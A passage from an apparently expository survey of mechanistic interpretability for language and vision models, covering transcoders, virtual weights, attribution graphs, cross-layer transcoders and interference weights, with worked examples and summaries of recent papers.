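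The fixed part can also connect a feature directly to the vocabulary. Dunefsky and colleagues call W_Eᵀ f_enc(j) a de-embedding, because it measures how strongly each token's embedding activates feature j. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

To avoid seeing only what they expected, the researchers tried to interpret randomly chosen features in the ninth layer without reading the text that activated them. They traced the contributions to one feature back to features whose de-embeddings were semicolons, surnames, years such as 1973 and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations, and its strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A guess made before seeing the examples is better evidence than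 an interpretation made afterwards, but this one did not come from the weights alone, because the researchers used activations from the unread prompts to decide which connections to follow.

Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, a larger relative of Marks's model, the researchers found clear patterns in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder harmed predictions no more than using an autoencoder with equally sparse features. But the researchers chose the learning rate by testing only transcoders, which may have disadvantaged the autoencoders.

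They also returned to the task in which GPT-2 small predicts the year a war ended. In one important MLP layer, some transcoder features responded to years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years after it. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder performed better than the layer's own neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance, and even the whole transcoder did not match the original layer. A later variant, the cross-layer transcoder, has features that write to several layers.

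### Describing features without running text

If virtual weights hold for every input, they might show what a feature does without a large collection of example texts. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tested this on transcoders for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with a method called WeightLens:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix to find tokens that might activate it, and its decoder vector by the output matrix to find tokens it promotes. Keep only extreme values, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.
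2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. Keep those at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, and add the tokens that describe those earlier features to the list of candidates.
3. Run the model on the candidate tokens and keep the ones that activate the feature.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues added the last step, which uses more than the weights, because some large virtual weights are noise (interference weights) and others matter only in certain contexts. They report that, for features that respond to particular tokens, WeightLens matched or outperformed methods that show example texts to a language model. But WeightLens can't give a stable description of a feature that no single token reliably activates, such as one that responds to a person only if the text has already mentioned them.

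For these features, the researchers developed CircuitLens, which does use example texts. It finds the earlier tokens that contributed to the feature through attention and hides irrelevant tokens. It then groups the examples by which features and heads contributed, and a language model describes each group. This can separate several meanings of one feature, but the explanation depends on which texts were chosen.

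In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) analyzed the weights of autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each feature's encoder vector with the input tokens and its decoder vector with the output tokens. They also multiplied the decoder vector by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer to see how the feature might affect where the heads attend. They called a feature semantic if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominated its scores.

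On the output side, about 24% of features in the smaller Gemma model and 26% in the larger one were semantic. These figures depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when they moved the cut-offs. Gemma uses one matrix for both input and output tokens, and its semantic features were most common in the first and last layers. Llama has separate matrices, and its early features matched input tokens but almost no output tokens, while more than half of the features in its last layer matched output tokens.

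To check the decoder readings, Liu and Deng switched off semantic features on the prompts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this changed the logit of the associated token more than switching off a similar non-semantic feature did. The experiment supports the decoder readings but can't test the encoder readings, because switching off a feature removes only what it writes. About three quarters of Gemma's features had no clear output tokens. Some may instead help direct attention, a role Liu and Deng found most often in the middle layers, though where a head attends also depends on the rest of the text.

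### Whose weights are these?

The virtual weights between transcoder features are part of the transcoders, not of the model they imitate. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a correct account of a transcoder may be a wrong account of the MLP layer, especially on text unlike the transcoder's training text. Good test scores don't rule out such an error. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions stay close to their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

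In 2026, researchers began to find that these features have more in common with the original network than this objection suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied the methods used on transcoders to ordinary MLP neurons, and in some settings found circuits as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) then compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons they imitate.

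Each neuron in these models has two sets of input weights, w_gate and w_up. From these it computes g = w_gate · h and u = w_up · h, and its activation is σ(g)u. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

A strongly positive activation therefore goes with a large u + g, and a strongly negative one with a large difference between u and g. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each neuron as two units, with encoder vectors w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron.

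In late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. They were active far more often than other features and accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. In circuits built from the transcoders, they made up at least 38% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. They were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features also resembled the MLP's computation more closely. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small input changes affected the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, and found that the two matched mainly on neuron features. They also trained transcoders from different random starting points and concluded that only neuron features recurred reliably. Their counts support this better for small dictionaries than for large ones. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred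 were neuron features, but in a dictionary of a million, only 10,500 of 22,000 were.

The objection is therefore weaker in late layers, where many virtual weights between transcoder features approximate connections between real neurons. But transcoders are also less necessary there. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons and trained a single matrix to correct the layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original predictions than they did with a transcoder. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately, so some of what it learned to reproduce made little difference to the predictions.

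Transcoders still separate some meanings that neurons do not. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones mixed several meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases. In 75.6% of 1,500 cases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons. These features are useful for finding phrases in text, but the network may not use them in its computation, since most features without a matching neuron were a poor fit to what the MLP does.

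## Tracing connections one prompt at a time, from 2025

The virtual weight between two transcoder features is the same on every input, but one feature's influence on another also depends on attention and normalisation, which change with the text. In March 2025, a group at Anthropic that included Olah published a method that works within this limit by mapping the connections separately for each prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

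### Features that write to many layers

Models often strengthen the same information in layer after layer. If each MLP layer has its own transcoder, each transcoder learns its own copy of the feature, and a map of the connections fills up with near-duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_l is the input to the MLP in layer l and y_l is its output, then

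a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec,k→l a_k

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the vector made by joining all the decoder vectors of feature i, and the constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the sparsity penalty.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of about 21.7%. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, the researchers estimated that a transcoder with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours to train on a high-end GPU.

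The cross-layer transcoder makes the maps simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1.

### A replacement that is exact on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's outputs for the MLP outputs and keeping the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is of limited use for explaining it.

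They therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they added back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fixed the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local replacement model's output then matches the original model's exactly on that prompt, but the match alone isn't evidence for the explanation. A transcoder that had learned nothing would also produce an exact match, because the added errors would supply the entire MLP output.

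When these values are fixed and the transcoder replaces the MLP layers, features interact linearly, apart from each feature's own threshold.

### Edges, errors and influence

An attribution graph is a graph of the active features on one prompt and their estimated contributions to each other and to the output. Its nodes also include the input tokens, the possible output tokens and the reconstruction errors. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

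A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up every linear route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t, including routes through frozen attention heads. Dunefsky and colleagues had used almost the same calculation with ordinary transcoders.

For example, suppose that s and t are at different positions and that two heads connect them. One head has an attention weight of 0.5 and would contribute 2 per unit of s at full attention. The other has an attention weight of 0.2 and would contribute −1.5. Then w is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7, and if s has an activation of 4, the edge is 2.8. On another prompt, the first head's attention weight might be only 0.1. With everything else the same, w falls to −0.1 and the edge to −0.4, so s now inhibits t instead of exciting it.

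The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. The graph therefore accounts for the whole input to each feature, but part of that input may come from error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so their contribution can't be traced further back.

To find the nodes that matter most for the output, the method also has to count indirect paths. It takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

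B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature Q and 20% from feature P. Q gets half of its input from P and half from an error node, while P gets all of its input from a token. P's influence on the output is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. All of that 0.6 comes from the token, and the remaining 0.4 comes from the error node.

Ameisen and colleagues call the token's share the replacement score. In a published example, the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score was 0.37, and 63% of the influence started at error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient because it counts direct inputs from features and tokens even if an error node lies further back. The completeness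 scores for the two setups were 0.80 and 0.78, respectively.

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. In the graph for one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87.

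Finally, the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, because many features are narrower than the concepts the researchers want to describe. For instance, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. Automatic clustering didn't produce all the groups they needed, so the simple diagrams in their publications depend on their judgement.

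Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for making the graphs. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind soon published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs.

### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the state's capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

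The graph contains both a two-step route from Dallas to Austin and a shortcut that works alongside it. In the two-step route, Dallas features excite Texas features, and features for the word "capital" excite features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the features that promote capitals together excite features that promote "Austin".

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues went back to the original model and inhibited each group of features they had already chosen and labeled. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the "Austin" features, but hardly affected the features that promote capitals in general. The model then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for "capital" instead weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers directly inhibited the features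 that promote capitals, the model no longer named a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, activated them on the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". This shouldn't have happened if the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Some replacements that weren't US states also changed the answer, but only when the researchers activated them more strongly.

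### How much the interventions establish

Some interventions that agree with a graph are not independent evidence for it. Features write to several layers, so the researchers had to choose how many layers to hold the MLP outputs at their changed values. Up to the last of these layers, the direct effect of one feature on another must agree with the graph, because both come from the same linear calculation. Later effects do test the graph, such as whether weakening the Texas feature also weakens the "Austin" feature and changes the answer.

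The interventions were also coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once. Setting them to zero was often not enough, so they used negative multiples of the original activations. *Circuit Tracing* usually reported the layer at which the intervention had the largest effect.

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence in the graph. The two agreed reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. The researchers also changed activations in both the original model and the local replacement model. The effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got worse over further layers as errors accumulated.

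The published examples are also among the more successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing. So the Dallas graph is good evidence that Haiku can combine two facts internally, but not that it usually does.

### Why a head attends where it does

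The most serious omission is attention. An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moves, but not why the head attends to a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues gave an example in which this makes the graph almost useless. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the next word should be "Sally". An induction head finds the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

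The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces Haiku's answer, "B", to a feature that responds to the text after option B, but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found three features that respond to correct answers and showed through interventions that they mattered, but could only guess how these features directed attention.

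The attention scores can be split up in much the same way as a feature's input. A head's score for attending from position t to position s is h(t)ᵀ W_QK h(s), apart from scaling. If each residual stream is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, plus a remainder, the part of the score due to features is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(t) aⱼ(s) dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. In the Sally example, the term pairing "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt" should be large. But with 100 features active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for each head and pair of positions.

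In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues described a method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into contributions from features and measures how much of each score remains unexplained. This answers part of the objection, but the share of attention a token receives still depends on the scores at all other positions.

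### Errors and silent features

Error nodes can hide the important part of a computation too. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in oddly spelled and capitalised words, it refused. Almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this, so the method may be weakest on the unusual inputs that safety researchers most want to understand.

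The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature can matter because something keeps it off. The same problem arose in the small network where x2 worked only by holding h at zero. In Haiku, features for refusing to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan does not show the suppressed features unless someone adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the Jordan question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This works when a researcher already suspects that something is missing and can think of a suitable comparison.

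### Shortcuts through the transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder may also skip steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues noticed this risk in the Copenhagen example. With a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and they then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening, so the graph is unfaithful if it happens in the original model.

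*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on a one-week research project that later became a paper at the ICML conference, argues that training encourages such shortcuts. The researchers built a network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

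g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and one of g and h is 1 if c and d differ. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four responded when one of the XORs was false. These features wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. In the real network, removing the connection between the layers prevents it from computing the answer. Transcoders trained separately on each layer recovered the intermediate step.

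This is because writing to an extra layer adds little to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the lengths of the features' decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, its joined decoder vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty therefore favours a single early feature that writes to every layer, if that feature can predict the later outputs.

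The evidence from language models is weaker. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also studied how Gemma-2-2B completes a sentence from the MIT software licence with "sell". With separate transcoders, they found features that promote present-tense verbs in general. Steering these features made the model predict "selling" instead, and the features also worked in a made-up licence. The researchers found no such features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph made the completion look purely memorised.

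They acknowledged that the cross-layer graph might be the correct one. Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and a shortcut that is easy with 16 inputs may be impossible with ordinary text. One commenter also thought the licence example might just reflect a feature that this transcoder happened to miss. Separate transcoders are not clearly more faithful overall, either. In perturbation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the directions of the effects matched those in the original model about as well with separate transcoders as with cross-layer ones.

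In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with exactly 360 active features per token. Training determined how these were distributed over the 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 features, more than the difficulty of reconstructing it would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. This is some evidence for the claim that early features help reconstruct the outputs of later layers. But most middle layers received 12 to 14 features, so they still relied partly on their own. The transcoder left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

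The original critics suggested adding up the decoder lengths for each layer separately, so that writing to more layers is penalized more. They had not tested this. A commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were distributed.

### Contribution and computation

Even an attribution graph with no missing steps shows only how much each node contributed on one prompt, not which function each node applies to its inputs. A computational graph shows those functions. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish the two in a section titled "Explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs".

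Suppose a node computes u × v, with u = 2 and v = 3. If a researcher freezes v, the edge from u is 2 × 3 = 6. A node that computes 3u has the same edge on this input, but if v changes to 5, the first node's value rises to 10 while the second's stays at 6. The graph for the original input doesn't show which of these functions a node computes, and freezing attention weights creates this ambiguity throughout a transformer.

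Bushnaq and colleagues also object that graphs built from a stand-in for the network make it hard for an engineer to tell which weights to edit. They instead split up the network's own parameters. They still draw attribution graphs between the resulting parts, so using real parameters doesn't remove the difference between a contribution and a function.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly agree about the limitation. They use the graphs to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses on the original model. They ultimately want interpretable units with interpretable connections that hold on every input, and they say a local attribution graph does not provide this.

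### From single prompts back to global weights

The cross-layer transcoder does have fixed virtual weights. If feature s writes to several layers before feature t reads from the stream, the virtual weight is

V(s, t) = (Σ_l d_s,l) · e_t

where d_s,l is the decoder vector that s writes to layer l, the sum covers the layers up to the one where t reads, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. This covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Routes through attention depend on the prompt.

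Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on single prompts partly because these virtual weights were hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, even if the two features are never active together. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. In a sample of features from the 18-layer model, some of the largest positive weights connected pairs that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. The researchers took this as a sign of interference weights, but not as proof, since these pairs might be active together in text they hadn't sampled.

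To filter out such connections, they multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how the two features behave on real text. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

ERA(s, t) = E[a_s when t is active, otherwise 0] × V(s, t)

where E is the average over all tokens. Weak activations often have mixed meanings, so a second version, target-weighted ERA or TWERA, gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active:

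TWERA(s, t) = (E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]) × V(s, t)

For example, take four tokens and four source features, each active on a different token with a strength of 2. The target t has activations of 0, 9, 1 and 0 on these tokens.

| Source | Activation of t when the source is active | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
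| S | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

P has a large positive weight but is never active with t, so both measures remove it. They treat Q and R differently because t is much stronger when Q is active. But they also remove S, even though S might be why t is off on the fourth token. A measure based on features being active together can't distinguish an irrelevant connection from one that successfully inhibits its target.

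For the feature that promotes games, ranking connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable. It also moved some connections with tiny virtual weights to the top, because their features were often active together. The ranking therefore depends on the text as well as the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* later treated both measures as rough substitutes for a weight's effect on the output.

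### A global circuit for addition

Another way to avoid interference is to study a small set of inputs and keep only the features that are active on them. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.

The researchers began with one prompt, "calc: 36+59=", in Haiku. Some features respond when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and these excite features for sums that end in 5. Other features estimate that the sum is around 92. The two paths combine to give 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. When they inhibited the features for the final 9, it answered 91, which the graph explains less well.

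The model can't go directly from the separate digits to a feature for their sum. A feature's input is a constant plus one number for each digit, so its inputs on different sums satisfy

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

If the feature is active on both sums that equal 5, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature is also active on a sum of 4 or 6. The features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, are the necessary intermediate step.

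The researchers then kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and examined their virtual weights. Most of the connections made sense. For instance, the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both excited features for numbers ending in 5. Together, the connections formed a general version of the circuit seen on the single prompt.

The result is encouraging, but addition is an unusually easy case because the researchers could plot each feature's activation on every possible sum. When they had only ordinary text examples, they often mislabelled the same features. For example, they thought a feature for "6 + 9" was for sums ending in 5. Most language has no complete set of inputs for checking a label.

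### Global circuits in vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tried to read global circuits from cross-layer transcoders in image models. They trained transcoders on CLIP, DINO and a model trained on labelled images. All three are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them much like tokens. The researchers multiplied each virtual weight by how often the two features were active together. This is similar to ERA but ignores how strongly the source feature is active.

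To find the circuit for a class such as "school bus", Chen and colleagues started from the last-layer features that were most active on images of that class and followed the strongest connections backwards. The weighting and the starting features both come from images, although they describe the global circuit as independent of the input. The virtual weights also leave out attention, which carries information between image patches.

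They tested the circuits on 50 classes by replacing the ten most important features for each class with their average activations:

| Model | Original accuracy | Random features | Virtual weight only | Active together only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

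Combining the two measures identified more important features than either did alone. The effect was large in CLIP but is less certain in DINO. Removing random features changed CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so DINO's 5-point difference between the last column and virtual weights alone may be noise.

Chen and colleagues also used the global circuits to look for misleading associations between concepts. Their method of correcting such associations beat earlier methods by 11 points on a set of bird photographs where the background can mislead a classifier, but it used circuits for individual images rather than the global circuits. The accuracy test also tests features rather than connections, because replacing a feature changes everything it writes to. Testing the connections would require removing a single virtual weight while leaving both of its features in place.

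## Interference between connections, measured in small models, 2025 to 2026

Ameisen and colleagues suspected that many of the virtual weights between their features were interference weights. They couldn't confirm it, because nobody knows which connections a model as large as Haiku needs. In 2025 and 2026, members of the same group at Anthropic studied interference in models small enough to check, first toy networks and then a tiny language model.

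Interference remains even when the right features have been found. Features in superposition have overlapping directions, and a virtual weight is a product of such directions, so the overlap appears as a weight between features that may be unrelated.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to copy three features from one layer to the next through a space with only two dimensions. It can give them the three directions from the sparse autoencoder example, which are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. If these directions are the columns of W, the network computes

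x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

and the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW:

| Output | Ideal weights from x1, x2, x3 | Virtual weights from x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1′ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| x2′ | 0, 1, 0 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| x3′ | 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 |

The ideal weights form the 3×3 identity matrix, which has rank three. No choice of directions can produce it, because a product that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two.

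As with the autoencoder, the output is correct when only one feature is active, but if x1 and x2 are both 1, the network outputs 0.5 for each. The three features inhibit each other only because the network lacks the space to represent them separately, but someone reading the weights might look for another reason.

The damage depends on the data as well as the directions. If x1 and x2 are never active together, the weight between them never changes the output. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) criticises the usual measures of interference for using only the overlap between directions, and adds statistics on the features' activations.

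*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between correlated features can strengthen the signal. For example, suppose two features always have the same activation a and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 0.71. All four virtual weights are then 0.5, and each feature's output is 0.5a + 0.5a = a. Removing the weight from the first feature to the second would halve the second feature's output.

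### Two definitions of an interference weight

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a larger version of this network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active on 2% of inputs. They described their note as very preliminary and asked readers to have low confidence in its claims.

They considered two definitions. The first compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, roughly the one the network would have if it had room to learn every connection between features separately:

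virtual weight = ideal weight + interference

In the three-feature network, the interference is the −0.5 between each pair.

Under the second definition, a virtual weight is real or interference depending on the change in loss, ΔL, when that weight alone is set to zero. The weight is real if the loss rises and interference if the loss falls or stays the same.

The two definitions can classify the same weight differently. Suppose that compression has reduced a useful weight from 1 to 0.8. The first definition splits the weight into a real part of 1 and interference of −0.2, while the second counts the whole weight as real because removing it would raise the loss. The first definition also leaves unclear what counts as ideal, since a network with more room might learn connections that the compressed network does not represent at all.

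### Why small weights can't simply be thrown away

Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network from a different random seed and compared its virtual weights with those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still did not agree. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared the weights between features and tokens in two language models.

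All the real weights in this toy network should ideally be 1, so they are easy to pick out by size. Real weights are harder to pick out in language models, where Bricken and colleagues had found that the plausible and implausible connections of a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, overlapped in size.

To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate

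y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a sparse matrix of 128 by 128 known connections with strengths between 0 and 1, and v is −0.1 for every output. The network had to pass all 128 features through 16 dimensions. A rough calculation shows why size is then a poor guide. Random unit vectors in 16 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√16, or 0.25, in either direction, so a real connection of strength 0.1 can be smaller than ordinary interference.

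The researchers tried several kinds of matrix to produce the overlap, but found none that kept all the properties they wanted when they trained the network to convergence.

### Cheap ways to detect interference

Both definitions require too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model, so Olah and colleagues tested four measures that require less: the size of the weight, ERA, TWERA, and how often the two features are active together. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The measures missed many real weights, but some of those hardly mattered. The results looked much more promising when the researchers instead measured the selected weights' share of the total benefit.

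That total sums the effects of removing each weight separately, which can differ from the effect of removing the weights together. If all three features in the two-dimensional network are active at 1, the sum for x1 is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which gives a squared error of 1. Removing either −0.5 weight reduces the error by 0.75, to 0.25. Removing both reduces it by 1, to zero, whereas adding the two separate reductions gives 1.5.

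Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, raised this objection and repeated the experiment with a method that considers many weights together. The method learns a score for every weight, so that the network works as well as possible when it keeps only the k highest-scoring weights, with k chosen at random at each training step. The learned scores did far better than the four low-compute measures, even on the original tests. Removing interference weights with this method lowered the network's loss, which is good evidence that those weights were harmful, although the network was still a toy model. To reproduce the original behaviour, Arora and colleagues also had to freeze the matrix that compresses the inputs.

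Another idea is to reconstruct the ideal weights using methods that recover a sparse signal from a few measurements. These methods would require the compressed weights to be a sum of contributions from the ideal ones. Olah and colleagues gave a counterexample in which two features share one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and the next layer has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4. Methods that split a network's parameters into components also assume that the components sum to the original parameters. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether these methods can separate out a known amount of interference.

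### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a network trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so every path between two nonlinear steps is an exact product of matrices. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer and kept its errors as a separate correction.

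They then wrote out every virtual weight. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary and the 1,024 positions in the text, 5,120 in all:

| Connection | Calculation | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input to logit, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
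| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million weights between features, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They can't all vary independently, so some of them are side effects of others.

One example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the titles of scientific papers. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any next token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP layer all give it a fairly high score, though none of the three ranks it first.

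### Effectiveness and helpfulness

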